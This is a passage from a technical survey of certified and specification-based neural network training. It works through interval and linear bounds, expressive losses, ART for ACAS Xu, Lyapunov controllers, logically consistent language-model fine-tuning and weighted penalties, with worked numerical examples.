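| ignore | 0.125 | 7.625 |

These limits allow a violation of up to 11.875, from an "ignore" score of 7.625 and a "report" score of −4.25. The true maximum is 6.375, at v = 5 and θ = 0.5. The bound is too high because the two scores cannot reach those limits at the same input. The "ignore" score reaches its upper limit only when ReLU(v + 0.5θ) is 6.25, while the "report" score reaches its lower limit only when ReLU(v + 0.5θ) is 0.25.

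Part of this error is easy to avoid by bounding the difference between the scores directly. The difference, ignore − report, is 2 · ReLU(v − θ) − 0.5 · ReLU(v + 0.5θ), and bounding it gives 2 · 4.5 − 0.5 · 0.25 = 8.875. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (De Palma, 2026) folds the subtraction into the last layer in this way.

Interval arithmetic can also produce a positive loss when the specification holds. Let f(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x) for x from 0 to 1, and require f(x) ≤ 0.5. The true output is always 0, but IBP bounds each term separately between 0 and 1. Its upper bound on the difference is therefore 1 − 0 = 1, which exceeds the limit by 0.5 and gives a loss of 0.5.

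Splitting the region in half tightens the bound. Each term lies between 0 and 0.5 when x is in the lower half, and between 0.5 and 1 when x is in the upper half, so the difference is at most 0.5 in both. The loss is then 0 on both halves, which proves the specification for the whole region. With n equal pieces the bound is 1/n, so the stricter rule f(x) ≤ 0.1 would need ten pieces.

The number of boxes grows quickly with the number of inputs. Halving the range of each of the five inputs of an ACAS Xu network produces 32 boxes. Doing the same for a 32-by-32-pixel colour image, which has 3,072 input values, would produce 2³⁰⁷² boxes.

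### What a loss of zero proves

Lin and colleagues show that if the loss computed from sound bounds is zero, the network satisfies the specification at every input in the region. A loss of zero from a search means only that the search found no violation. For the one-weight network with w = 1.05, ten random points usually give a loss of 0, but IBP gives the exact maximum, 1.05, and therefore a loss of 0.05.

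A positive loss computed from bounds can come from a real violation or, as with ReLU(x) − ReLU(x), from loose bounds. Lin and colleagues' theorem also doesn't fully cover strict comparisons. Their loss for "report > ignore" is zero when the scores are equal, so a loss of zero proves only that "report" scores at least as high as "ignore". Requiring a small margin between the scores fixes this.

The proof covers only the regions used to compute the loss. For a local specification, these are the regions around the training images, and a new image needs its own calculation. With IBP, that calculation takes only about as much computation as running the network twice.

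Classifiers add a complication because their usual loss never reaches zero. Let mᵢ be a guaranteed lower limit on the lead of the correct label over another label i, across the whole region. Certified training puts these limits into the cross-entropy formula:

log(1 + Σ e^(−mᵢ))

This loss is always positive, but a value below log 2, about 0.69, is enough for a proof. The sum is then less than 1, so each e^(−mᵢ) is less than 1 and each lead is positive. The test applies to one image at a time, because an average below 0.69 over many images can include some with much higher losses.

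In De Palma's experiments, attacks often found no violation where a verifier could not prove that none existed. One network was trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, using only attacks. The specification required the correct label to keep the highest score when every pixel value changes by at most 2/255. AutoAttack, a standard collection of attacks, failed to change the correct answer for 73.3 per cent of the test images, but a verifier with up to ten minutes per image proved the specification for only 1.2 per cent of the first 500. For a second network, whose training also used bounds, the AutoAttack figure was slightly lower, at 70.7 per cent, but the verifier succeeded on 64.4 per cent. The first network may well satisfy the specification around many of the images without a proof, but nobody can show it in a reasonable time.

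### Linear bounds

IBP forgets that two quantities depend on the same input. Linear bounds keep track of this by enclosing each unit between two linear functions of the inputs. If the input z of a ReLU ranges from l to u, with l below zero and u above it, then

a·z ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u·(z − l)/(u − l)

for any slope a from 0 to 1. If the range doesn't cross zero, the ReLU is itself linear there and needs no approximation.

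For x from 0 to 1, both terms of ReLU(x) − ReLU(x) therefore equal x, and the bound on their difference is exactly 0 without splitting. For x from −1 to 1, the bound depends on a, the slope of the lower line. The upper line is (x + 1)/2. Subtracting a lower line with a = ½ leaves ½ at every x, which proves f(x) ≤ 0.5. With a = 0 or a = 1, the bound is 1, no better than IBP's.

CROWN is a widely used method of this kind. CROWN-IBP requires less computation, using intervals for the hidden layers and linear bounds for the output. Even tighter methods bound a ReLU together with the layer before it, or several ReLUs jointly, but require more computation. Complete verifiers combine such bounds with branch and bound, which splits a ReLU into its two linear pieces, bounds each case, and keeps splitting until every case is settled.

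*Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) reports that training with tighter relaxations consistently does worse than training with IBP. This is surprising, because tighter bounds penalise fewer violations that don't exist. The paper cites two explanations.

Tighter bounds may make the loss harder to minimise, partly because it can jump. A common rule sets the lower line's slope a to 1 if u is larger than −l and to 0 otherwise, because this leaves the smaller gap between the two lines. Suppose l = −1 and u rises from 0.99 to 1.01. The lower bound on ReLU(z) drops from 0 to −1, although the region has hardly changed. The bound's gradient on either side of the jump does not reflect this drop.

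The other explanation is that IBP training produces networks for which interval bounds are tight. Suppose both terms of the small example have a weight k, so that f(x) = k·ReLU(x) − k·ReLU(x). On the region from 0 to 1 the interval bound is k, so training on it makes k smaller even though the output is 0 for every k. A linear bound is already 0, so training on it does not change k. IBP therefore discourages computations that rely on large terms cancelling. This makes the network easier to verify, but it also rules out functions that the network might need to fit the data. De Palma notes recent work on the greater representational power of networks trained with tighter bounds, and on smoothing the loss so that training can benefit from those bounds. If that work succeeds, the advantage of loose bounds may be temporary.

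Even IBP training is unstable if it starts at the full radius, so programs usually start with a radius of 0 and increase it gradually. They may also begin with the ordinary data loss and shift weight to the bound-based loss over the same period.

### Losses between an attack and a bound

The loss at an attack's input underestimates the worst-case loss, and the loss computed from bounds overestimates it. In *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations*, De Palma, Bunel and colleagues (2023) study losses between these two. They call a family of losses with parameter α expressive if it increases continuously from the attack loss at α = 0 to the bound-based loss at α = 1.

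Three of the losses can each be computed in one line of arithmetic. Suppose a classifier has two labels. At the input the attack finds, the correct label leads by 1.5, so the attack loss A is 0.201. The bounds guarantee only that the lead is at least −5, so the bound-based loss B is 5.007.

| Loss | Formula | Value at α = 0.01 | Value at α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MTL-IBP | (1 − α)·A + α·B | 0.249 | 2.604 |
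| CC-IBP | cross-entropy for a lead of (1 − α)·1.5 + α·(−5) | 0.214 | 1.910 |
| Exp-IBP | A^(1−α) · B^α | 0.208 | 1.004 |

The same α means different things in different losses, so a value tuned for one cannot be reused in another. SABR, an older method, is also expressive. It draws a small box around the input the attack finds, shifting the box if necessary to keep it inside the allowed region, and applies IBP only to that box. The size of the box acts as α.

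When α is below 1, these losses can be lower than the true worst case, so a low value is no longer a proof, and a verifier has to provide one after training. But the networks keep more of their standard accuracy, the share of unaltered test images that they classify correctly. De Palma and colleagues found that standard accuracy fell steadily as α rose, while the share of images that a strong verifier could verify often rose and then fell. For MTL-IBP on CIFAR-10, the α values that gave the best compromise were between 0.001 and 0.01 at a radius of 2/255 and near 0.5 at 8/255.

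Earlier work assumed that the best loss is the one closest to the true worst case. De Palma and colleagues tested this by running branch and bound for 15 seconds on each comparison between labels, for 100 validation images. At 2/255, the best networks came from losses above the branch-and-bound estimate, and at 8/255 from losses below it. The estimate is an upper bound, so a loss above it is also above the true worst case, which makes the 2/255 result good evidence against the assumption. The 8/255 result is weaker evidence, since a loss below the estimate may be closer to the true worst case than the estimate is.

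Work published in 2026 tries to improve the attack part of the mixture with a teacher, a network already trained against attacks. De Palma trains the new network to also reproduce the teacher's internal values. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, averaged over six runs, this raised standard accuracy from 79.8 to 81.6 per cent and the share of proved images from 63.5 to 64.4 per cent. At 8/255, only standard accuracy clearly improved. Melis and colleagues instead train the new network to match the teacher's output probabilities. In a common set-up, they report up to 5.4 percentage points more proved images than when matching internal values.

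### Accuracy on image benchmarks

In this literature, certified accuracy means verified satisfaction of the specification that the correct label keeps the highest score. A timeout counts as a failure, so the figure also depends on the verifier and its time limit.

The newest comparison covering the main methods is by Kaulen and colleagues, from June 2026. They tried 300 settings of each method on each benchmark, with the same seven-layer network, and gave the final verifier up to 1,000 seconds per image. For each method, they compared two of their networks with earlier published results, and the table shows whichever of the two networks has the higher certified accuracy. Tiny ImageNet is a harder set of photographs with 200 classes.

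| Data set and radius | Method | Standard accuracy (%) | Certified accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | IBP | 69.18 | 55.99 |
| | CROWN-IBP | 76.33 | 60.94 |
| | SABR | 80.15 | 64.44 |
| | MTL-IBP | 79.87 | 64.54 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | IBP | 50.98 | 35.35 |
| | CROWN-IBP | 52.47 | 34.41 |
| | SABR | 54.93 | 34.96 |
| | MTL-IBP | 54.18 | 35.27 |
| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | IBP | 32.12 | 21.60 |
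| | CROWN-IBP | 30.82 | 22.20 |
| | SABR | 40.61 | 28.86 |
| | MTL-IBP | 39.75 | 30.67 |

Kaulen and colleagues treat differences of up to half a point as noise. By that standard, mixing in an attack improves both accuracies at the small radii, but at 8/255 it does not improve on the certified accuracy of plain IBP, a method from 2018. Standard accuracy at that radius is also low. De Palma's teacher network, trained only against attacks of the same size, correctly classified 78.2 per cent of the unaltered images, but the verifier could not prove the specification for any of the 500 images tested.

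The table also shows that looser bounds do not always give better training results. CROWN-IBP uses tighter bounds than IBP, and at 2/255 it does much better on both measures. Kaulen and colleagues found that CROWN-IBP should keep more weight on its linear bounds until the end of training at 2/255, and almost none at 8/255. So the advantage of intervals seems to depend on the size of the region.

All these figures are somewhat optimistic. Kaulen and colleagues chose settings on the test images, as is usual in the field, and when they used separate validation images instead, the results on CIFAR-10 were almost always worse. These methods are also not the best available for every case. De Palma and colleagues list 54.8 per cent standard and 40.4 per cent certified accuracy at 8/255 for SortNet, a network whose architecture limits how fast its outputs can change.

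### Splitting the region during training

Splitting is impractical for images but works for controllers with few inputs. ART, short for Abstraction Refinement-guided Training, splits the regions of a global specification while it trains the network. Each round has four steps:

1. Compute the bound-based loss on every box and add up the results.
2. Stop if this sum is zero and the data loss is low enough.
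3. Otherwise, change the weights by one gradient step that lowers the sum of the specification loss and the data loss.
4. Take the boxes with the largest losses and cut each of them in half.

ART multiplies the width of each side by the slope of the loss with respect to that side, and cuts the side with the largest product. In the driving example, one cut through each input range lowers the largest violation from 11.875 to 9.125 before any weight has changed. Training reached a loss of zero after 11 rounds, with 76 boxes.

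Lin and colleagues applied ART to the 45 ACAS Xu networks, 36 of which violated at least one of their specifications. They used a form of linear bounds and split the input space into up to 5,000 boxes before the first weight update. The original training data aren't public, so the researchers drew 10,000 random inputs for training and 5,000 for testing, and labelled them with the original networks' outputs.

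| Original networks | Splitting | Networks proved safe | Mean accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36 unsafe | yes | 36 | 96.10 |
| 36 unsafe | no | 34 | 94.45 |
| 9 safe | yes | 9 | 96.25 |
| 9 safe | no | 8 | 94.29 |

Splitting improved both safety and accuracy, and raised the average training time only from 58 to 69 seconds per network. The accuracy figures measure agreement with the original network, so a corrected network loses accuracy when it avoids a forbidden answer that the original gives. The nine networks that were already safe don't have this problem, and ART lowered their accuracy by nearly four percentage points. *Self-Correcting Neural Networks For Safe Classification* (2021), which proposes a competing method, repeated the experiment. ART again made all 45 networks safe, but the mean accuracy was about 94 per cent, a loss of nearly six points.

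Lin and colleagues also trained eight of the networks on 5,000 points sampled from the specified regions, computing the loss at each point instead of from bounds. This failed to enforce the specifications in most cases. But the points were sampled randomly, so the result is weak evidence of how well a good gradient-based search would have done.

Training doesn't always bring the loss to zero. On a data set for predicting whether two vehicles will collide, ART stopped at a positive loss, with 481 of 500 specifications proved and an accuracy of 96.8 per cent. Without splitting, the figures were 420 and 86.3 per cent. The network that came with the data satisfied only 328 specifications but had an accuracy of 99.9 per cent.

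### Which specifications bounds can handle

Cordeiro and colleagues observe that certified training gives stronger guarantees than differentiable logics but can usually express fewer specifications. Most of the methods for images handle only the specification that the correct label keeps the highest score within a fixed radius. But ART accepts any box of inputs and any combination of linear inequalities on the outputs, joined by "and", "or" and "not", which covers all ten ACAS Xu specifications.

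A specification with several comparisons needs rules for combining their violations, whether these come from a search or from bounds. ART takes the largest violation for "and" and the smallest for "or". DL2's rules would also work because its sum and product never fall when a violation rises. Applying them to upper limits on the violations therefore gives an upper limit on the DL2 loss, and an upper limit of zero again proves that the specification holds. The STL formula lacks this property because its loss can rise when one of the conditions improves.

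Disjunctions are harder to handle with bounds than conjunctions. Suppose two comparisons joined by "or" have signed violations x − 0.5 and 0.5 − x, for x from 0 to 1. At least one comparison holds at every x, but each violation has an upper bound of 0.5 over the region, so the loss is 0.5. Cutting the region at x = 0.5 reduces the loss to zero, because one comparison holds throughout each half. Property 2 of ACAS Xu can require cuts for the same reason, since the turn that scores worse than "clear of conflict" may vary across the box.

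When the permitted inputs don't form a box, a larger box around them gives a valid upper bound, but the loss then also penalises the network for its behaviour at inputs that the specification doesn't cover. Splitting the box helps here too, because the program can discard every piece that contains no permitted inputs.

A differentiable logic with a gradient search remains more practical than a bound-based loss when the output condition is not linear. Flinkow and colleagues cite a rule about the total probability of the labels "baby", "boy", "girl", "man" and "woman", which trains an image classifier to treat mistaking a man for a boy as a smaller error than mistaking him for a bicycle. ART's linear inequalities cannot express such a rule because a probability is a ratio of exponentials of the scores. A search needs only the formula's value and slope at one input at a time, whereas a bound-based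 loss needs a valid bounding rule for every operation in the formula.

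## Training on the specification alone

Constraint-only training minimizes only the specification loss. It is an option when no labels are available, when the specification tightly constrains what the network may compute, or when a trained network needs correction. The main risk is that many functions usually satisfy a specification, and training may produce an unwanted one.

### The training loop

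Daggitt and colleagues show the procedure for the controller of their car in a crosswind:

1. Compile the specification into a DL2 loss.
2. Give the network to this loss, which returns a single number.
3. Compute the slope of that number with respect to every weight, and let the optimiser change the weights.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for a fixed number of rounds.

The loop never reads a data set. The compiled loss chooses its own inputs from the range that "for every" covers.

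The car's specification is unusually informative. If x is the current sensor reading of the car's position and y the previous one, both between −3.25 and 3.25, it requires

−1.25 < controller(x, y) + 2x − y < 1.25

so the output must stay within 1.25 of y − 2x. That target ranges from −9.75 to 9.75, which rules out any constant output. All networks that satisfy the specification therefore compute roughly the same function on these inputs. The paper presents the loop as an example of the interface and reports no training results for it. It also warns that a network may still violate the specification after such training.

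The example in *Training with a specification*, a page of Vehicle's documentation, adds a data loss to the specification loss, with equal weight. The default search on that page follows the gradient, with ten samples and five steps. The page gives DL2 as the default logic in one place and Vehicle's own logic in another, so it is safer to set the logic explicitly.

### Many functions satisfy one specification

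For the one-weight network and its rule f(x) ≤ 1, the specification loss is max(w − 1, 0). Gradient descent with a step size of 0.1 moves w from 2 to 1 in ten steps. When w is below 1, the slope is zero, so a network that starts there never changes.

| Starting weight | Final weight | Specification loss | Data loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 0.417 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.67 |
| −3 | −3 | 0 | 10.4 |

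All three final networks satisfy the rule, but the data loss at w = −3 is 25 times the data loss at w = 1. The step size also affects the result. With a step size of 0.3, w falls from 2 to 0.8 in four steps and stops there, with a data loss of 0.6. In general, a specification defines a set of acceptable functions, and the starting point and the optimiser determine which of them training produces.

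A constant function often satisfies the specification. A network that gives the same output for every input satisfies every rule of the form "a small change in the input causes only a small change in the output". Similarly, a network that always gives "clear of conflict" the lowest score satisfies Property 2 of ACAS Xu and never advises a turn. The rule that the correct label keeps the highest score excludes constant functions, but only because it contains the labels. With ten equally common classes, a constant classifier satisfies it for at most a tenth of the images.

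### Physical laws in place of labels

In *Label-Free Supervision of Neural Networks with Physics and Domain Knowledge*, Stewart and Ermon (2016) tested how well a known physical law can replace labels. They filmed 65 throws of a pillow and trained a network to predict the pillow's height from a single image. For every five consecutive images, the program fits the predicted heights with a parabola that has the curvature gravity produces, and the loss is the total distance between the heights and the parabola. A constant output has a positive loss because a flat line lacks this curvature. On new images, the predictions had a correlation of 90.1 per cent with heights measured by hand, compared with 94.5 per cent for a network trained on labels.

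Even here, the law doesn't fully determine the answer. A thrown object also moves sideways at a nearly constant speed, so its height plus any multiple of its horizontal position follows a parabola with the same curvature. The trained network still output something close to the height, and the only extra measure used was dropout, a standard technique that randomly switches off units during training to prevent overfitting.

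The same approach failed for a man walking at constant speed. The loss measured how far five predicted positions were from steady motion. With this loss alone, the network always converged to a constant output, which counts as steady motion at speed zero. Stewart and Ermon therefore added a reward for variation in the output, and a penalty for leaving the range from 0 to 10, since the reward alone would favour ever larger outputs. The correlation then reached 95.4 per cent, though this figure is somewhat generous because they rescaled the predictions separately for each walk before comparing them with the true positions.

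Stewart and Ermon's third experiment used a logical rule about images of video-game characters, "if Peach is present, Mario is present". Two networks that always answer "present" satisfy this rule, so they had to add three loss terms and make each network base its answer on a single small region of the image. Most of the guidance then came from these additions rather than the rule.

A symmetry in the loss causes another kind of ambiguity. In *Physics-constrained indirect supervised learning* (2020), reflecting the predicted trend does not change the loss, so training directly on it produces the mirror image of the correct trend with 50 per cent probability.

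Engineers accept these difficulties when labels are hard to produce. *Neural Network Optimal Power Flow via Energy Gradient Flow and Unified Dynamics* (2025) addresses how to operate a power grid under a given demand. Training on labels would require running a solver in advance for many demands. The paper's method instead draws random demands and minimises the error in the power-flow equations. A solution with zero error is physically consistent, but many solutions are, so finding the cheapest one requires a further criterion.

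### Graph distances without labels

Fischer and colleagues tested DL2 without labels on a problem from graph theory. The network has to find the distance, counted in edges, from vertex 0 of a graph to every vertex. They generated random connected graphs with 15 vertices and used 300 for training, 150 for validation and 150 for testing. The network's input is a 15-by-15 table of which vertices are connected, and its output is 15 distances. Between them are three hidden layers of 1,000 units. The printed constraints on the distances d are:

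- d(0) = 0.
- d(v) ≥ 0 for every vertex v.
- d(v′) ≤ d(v) + 1 for every edge from v to v′.
- d(v′) = d(v) + 1 for at least one edge from v to v′, where v′ is not vertex 0.

Fischer and colleagues compared the result with a network trained on the true distances and with a rule that always answers 1:

| Method | Mean squared error on the distances |
|---|---|
| Training on true distances | 0.0895 |
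| DL2 loss without labels | 0.1030 |
| Always answering 1 | 0.6680 |

An error of 0.1030 corresponds to a typical mistake of about a third of an edge, only slightly worse than with labels. The paper introduces its training experiments by saying that they all added a cross-entropy term. This experiment can't have used one in the usual sense, because cross-entropy needs labels, and the paper describes this network as trained with the DL2 loss.

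The fourth constraint is too weak as printed. In a chain of three vertices, 0–1–2, the distances 0, 1 and 0 satisfy all four constraints, although vertex 2 is two edges from vertex 0. The constraint should require such an edge for every vertex v′ other than 0. The low error suggests that the program used this stronger version.

With the stronger version, the constraints determine the distances exactly. Along a shortest path from vertex 0 to v, d rises by at most 1 per edge, so d(v) can't exceed the true distance. Every vertex other than 0 also has a neighbour whose value is exactly 1 lower. Since no value is negative, a path from v that keeps moving to such a neighbour must end at vertex 0. This path has d(v) edges, so the true distance can't exceed d(v).

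The experiment shows that constraint-only training can come close to ordinary training when the specification is complete. However, the test is small and the baseline is weak. The input shows directly which vertices are neighbours of vertex 0, so a rule that answers 1 for those and 2 for the others would have been a more informative baseline. Fischer and colleagues also report only the error, not how often the constraints held.

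### Learning a Lyapunov function

An incomplete specification does no harm if any function that satisfies it will do. Lyapunov functions are an example. Control engineers use them to prove that a system settles at a goal state, such as a pendulum balanced upright. A Lyapunov function V works like the energy of a system with friction, which keeps falling until the system is at rest. If the goal is the state 0 and V̇(x) is the rate at which V changes as the system moves through state x, the conditions are

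V(0) = 0

V(x) > 0 and V̇(x) < 0 for every other x in the region

For a system that moves according to dx/dt = −x, V(x) = x² is a Lyapunov function because V̇(x) = 2x · (−x) = −2x². So is 5x², and either one proves stability. For most systems, nobody knows a suitable V in advance, so there are no labels to train on.

Chang, Roohi and Gao (2020), in *Neural Lyapunov Control*, train V and a controller together. Their loss is the average, over sampled states x, of

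max(0, −V(x)) + max(0, V̇(x)) + V(0)²

After each round of training, a solver called dReal searches for states that violate the conditions. The program adds any it finds to the samples and trains again, until dReal proves that none exist. For the pendulum, this proof covers all states within a distance of 6 of the goal, except for a small ball around the goal, where rounding errors would interfere. The table of results implies that this ball has a radius of 0.2. *Region of Attraction Estimate Learning and Verification for Nonlinear Systems* (2025) counts this gap among the method's weaknesses, since the proof guarantees convergence only outside the ball.

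If V is 0 everywhere, all three terms of the loss are 0, even though the conditions require V to be positive away from the goal. dReal would reject this V, but training on its counterexamples would not change the weights, because the loss is 0 at each of them. Multiplying an incorrect V by 0.1 also cuts the first two terms to a tenth without correcting any violations. Requiring V to exceed a small positive margin away from the goal would exclude the zero solution. The printed algorithm also mistakenly adds the gradient to the weights instead of subtracting it, so code copied from it would raise the loss.

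Chang and colleagues initialize the controller as a linear-quadratic regulator, a standard design that works near the goal, because good controllers are hard to reach from random weights. V can start from random weights.

The Lyapunov conditions also don't determine the size of the region of attraction, the set of starting states from which the system is certain to reach the goal. Chang and colleagues add a term that rewards larger values of V, and observe that it can greatly change the resulting controller. *Neural-NPV Control* (2026) first trains only to reduce violations of the conditions at counterexamples, then adds a loss that enlarges the region.

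Yang, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback*, change the specification as well. Earlier methods required V to fall everywhere in a box around the goal. This can be impossible, since a system may have states in the box from which no controller of the given kind can recover. The new version requires, for every state x in the box,

V(x) ≥ ρ, or V(next state) ≤ (1 − κ) · V(x) and the next state is in the box

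where ρ marks the edge of the certified region and κ sets how fast V must fall. The loss translates "and" into a weighted sum of violations and "or" into their minimum. For a drone that moves in a vertical plane, projected gradient descent always found counterexamples to the old version during training. With the new version, training reached a point where the search found none.

The zero solution can't occur, because V contains a term that is positive everywhere except at the goal. But the new version creates another easy solution, because V(x) ≥ ρ can hold for almost every state, which leaves a tiny certified region. Yang and colleagues choose some states that the region should include and penalise the network when V exceeds ρ there. They also penalise large weights to make verification easier. When the controller can't observe the full state, they add a loss for the network that estimates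 it. None of these terms uses labels, but the Lyapunov conditions don't specify them, so the engineer has to choose them.

Training uses only the gradient search, which takes little compute, and the verifier α,β-CROWN provides the proof afterwards. This took 33 seconds for a pendulum, 1.1 hours for the drone when the controller could observe the full state, and 8.9 hours for the drone with a simulated laser sensor. The largest system has eight dimensions, so the method is still far from handling controllers that work with camera images.

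Yang and colleagues also note reports of errors and reproducibility problems in Chang and colleagues' results beyond two dimensions. Chang and colleagues relaxed the conditions slightly for their two largest examples to avoid numerical problems in dReal. Their pendulum result is therefore stronger evidence than their results for the larger systems. More recently, *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling* (2025) reports certified regions 5 to 150,000 times larger by volume than those of the methods it compares against, and verification that can be 40 to 10,000 times faster than with dReal.

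### Logical consistency in language models

A language model can contradict itself, for example by answering that an albatross is a bird and then that it is not an animal. *Logically Consistent Language Models via Neuro-Symbolic Integration* (Calanzone, Teso and Vergari, 2025) fine-tunes models to avoid this with semantic loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that a formula holds. The probabilities come from the model's answers to questions such as "Is a daffodil a flower?", and the paper describes semantic loss as its only loss.

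Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.9 that a daffodil is a flower and 0.4 that it is mortal, and the rule is "if it is a flower, it is mortal". The rule fails only if the daffodil is a flower and not mortal, which has probability 0.9 · 0.6 = 0.54. The loss is −log(1 − 0.54), or about 0.78. Training can lower the loss by making the model more confident that daffodils are mortal or less confident that they are flowers. An earlier version of the work, *Towards Logically Consistent Language Models via Probabilistic Reasoning* (2024), acknowledges that the loss can therefore make a model less factual.

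The remedy is to add the known fact to the formula, which becomes "it is a flower, and if it is a flower, it is mortal". This holds only if it is both a flower and mortal, so the loss is −log(0.9 · 0.4), or about 1.02, and training raises both probabilities. This loss equals −log 0.9 − log 0.4, the ordinary cross-entropy loss for two questions with the answer "yes". Training therefore still uses labelled data, even without a separate data loss, because the formula now contains the labels.

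The first experiment used Macaw-Large, a question-answering model with 770 million weights. It was trained on facts about seven entities and tested on facts about 85. Training with semantic loss raised the model's factual accuracy (F1 score) from 0.81 to 0.96 and the share of implications it satisfied from 0.83 to 0.99. Cross-entropy training on the same facts alone reduced the F1 score to 0.03, because about nine in ten facts were false and the model learned to answer "false" to almost everything. Semantic loss had an advantage in this comparison because it also used the implications, from which it could derive further labels.

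### What fine-tuning on a specification forgets

Daggitt and colleagues also suggest training on a specification loss as a separate step after ordinary training. The network then starts from weights that fit the data, which avoids most trivial solutions, but nothing in the loss preserves what the network has learned.

The one-weight network shows how this happens. At w = 2 it fits all three data points but violates the rule f(x) ≤ 1 for inputs above 0.5. Fine-tuning lowers w to 1, which corrects the violation but also halves the output at x = 0.5 from 1 to 0.5, even though the old output was correct and satisfied the rule. A larger network could instead compute the smaller of 2x and 1, which fits the first two data points exactly and has a data loss of 0.333, compared with 0.417 at w = 1. The specification loss is 0 for both functions, so training on it alone does not favor the one that fits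 the data better.

Calanzone and colleagues measured such side effects on LLaMa-2-7b, a language model with seven billion weights. The table shows its results before and after fine-tuning on different formulas. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts ordinary text, here from Wikipedia, so lower is better. The other columns show how often the model is factually correct, how often it gives opposite answers to a statement and its negation, and how often implications agree with its own answers.

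| Formula used for fine-tuning | Perplexity | Factual accuracy | Negation | Implication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.30 | 0.27 | 0.34 | 0.45 |
| Negation only | 62.21 | 0.22 | 0.48 | 0.14 |
| Implication with known facts | 67.15 | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.99 |
| Both | 62.23 | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.76 |

After fine-tuning on implications, the model satisfied almost all of them but gave the same answer to a statement and its negation 99 per cent of the time, in effect having learned to ignore the word "not". Fine-tuning on negation made the model less consistent on implications. Including both in the formula prevented either kind of consistency from collapsing, but somewhat reduced factual accuracy. Calanzone and colleagues recommend this combination when it isn't clear which rules will matter.

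The paper also concludes that its method does not harm fluency, but perplexity rose by 19 to 28 per cent in these runs. Cross-entropy fine-tuning raised perplexity more, to 116.85, although it used a different set of facts. For a newer model, Llama-3.1-8B, the paper reports a perplexity of 78.22 both before and after fine-tuning. Exactly equal values would be surprising if the weights had changed, so this result is weak evidence that fine-tuning preserved fluency.

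Training can also reduce consistency with a rule that is part of the formula. In a test with ConceptNet, a database of everyday facts, fine-tuning on all the rules raised factual accuracy from 0.21 to 0.72 but lowered consistency with reversed implications, such as "if it is not an animal, it is not a dog", from 0.84 to 0.59.

### Staying close to the old network

A penalty on changes to the weights can limit forgetting. For the one-weight network, the objective could be

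max(w − 1, 0) + μ · (w − 2)²

where μ sets the strength of the penalty. For any positive μ up to 0.5, the minimum is at w = 1, the allowed weight closest to the old one. The penalty also corrects overshooting, since it pulls a weight of 0.8 back towards 1. But if μ is 1, the minimum is at w = 1.5, where the network still breaks the rule. A penalty that is too strong therefore protects the violation along with everything else.

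Distance between weights is also a poor measure of how much the behaviour changes. Let f(x) = a·b·x with a = 100 and b = 0.02, which is again f(x) = 2x. Raising a by 0.01 barely changes the outputs, whereas raising b by 0.01 increases all of them by half.

Calanzone and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMa-2-7b with LoRA, which leaves the original weights fixed and trains a small correction added to them. LoRA restricts the form of the change but not its effect on the outputs, and the declines in the table above occurred despite it. They did not run the same training without LoRA, so the experiment doesn't show how much forgetting LoRA prevented.

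The alternative is to penalise changes in the outputs. This requires a set of inputs but no labels, because the old network provides the targets. In the small example, the average squared change at the inputs 0, 0.5 and 1 is (1.25/3) · (w − 2)², which equals the original data loss because the old network fitted the data perfectly. Lin and colleagues used the same idea when they labelled random inputs with the outputs of the original ACAS Xu networks. Such a penalty is in effect a data loss, so its weight against the specification loss must be chosen just as carefully. It also preserves the old network's mistakes wherever the specification does not rule them out.

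## Adding the specification loss to a data loss

A mixed objective trains on the data and the specification together, so that the data loss can select among the many functions that satisfy the specification. The usual objective is a weighted sum, which papers write in two forms:

data loss + λ · specification loss

α · data loss + (1 − α) · specification loss

Dividing the second form by α gives the first, with λ = (1 − α)/α. An α of 0.5 corresponds to λ = 1, 0.9 to λ ≈ 0.11, and 0.1 to λ = 9. Both forms have their minimum at the same weights, but the second form's gradient is α times the first's, so plain gradient descent takes smaller steps when α is small.

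The meaning of λ differs between papers. Flinkow, Pearlmutter and Monahan (2023), in *Comparing Differentiable Logics for Learning Systems*, multiply only the specification loss by λ. In their 2025 framework paper, Flinkow and colleagues multiply the data loss by λ and the specification loss by 1 − λ. A λ of 0.8 in the 2025 paper therefore gives the same relative weighting as a λ of 0.25 in the 2023 paper.

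### How large the weight must be

For the one-weight network f(x) = w·x and the rule f(x) ≤ 1, the data loss is (1.25/3) · (w − 2)² and the DL2 loss is max(w − 1, 0). Above w = 1, the slope of the weighted sum is

(2.5/3) · (w − 2) + λ

which is zero at w = 2 − 1.2λ. This minimum reaches w = 1 when λ = 5/6. For any larger λ it stays there, because the specification loss is flat below 1 and the data loss pulls w back up.

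| λ | α | Weight w at the minimum | Largest violation | Data loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.43 | 0.7 | 1.49 | 0.49 | 0.11 |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 1.4 | 0.4 | 0.15 |
| 0.83 | 0.55 | 1 | 0 | 0.417 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0.417 |
| 10 | 0.09 | 1 | 0 | 0.417 |

The equal weights in the sample code of Vehicle's tutorial would therefore satisfy this specification, while α = 0.7 would leave the output almost 50 per cent above the limit. An engineer can't tell this from the value of α alone and has to measure the violation after training.

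Early progress on both losses doesn't show that they are compatible. If training starts at w = 3, both losses push w down until it reaches 2, after which they push it in opposite directions. Similarly, *Learning with Logical Constraints but without Shortcut Satisfaction* (2024) describes accuracy and constraint satisfaction in its own method as first improving together and then competing, until they can no longer both improve.

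### Exact and inexact penalties

Squaring the violation changes the result. The minimum of the data loss plus λ · max(w − 1, 0)² lies at

w = 1 + (5/6)/(5/6 + 2λ)

which is 1.29 for λ = 1, 1.04 for λ = 10 and 1.004 for λ = 100. The violation shrinks as λ grows but never reaches zero. The slope of a squared violation vanishes as the violation does, so close to the limit the penalty is too weak to balance the data loss.

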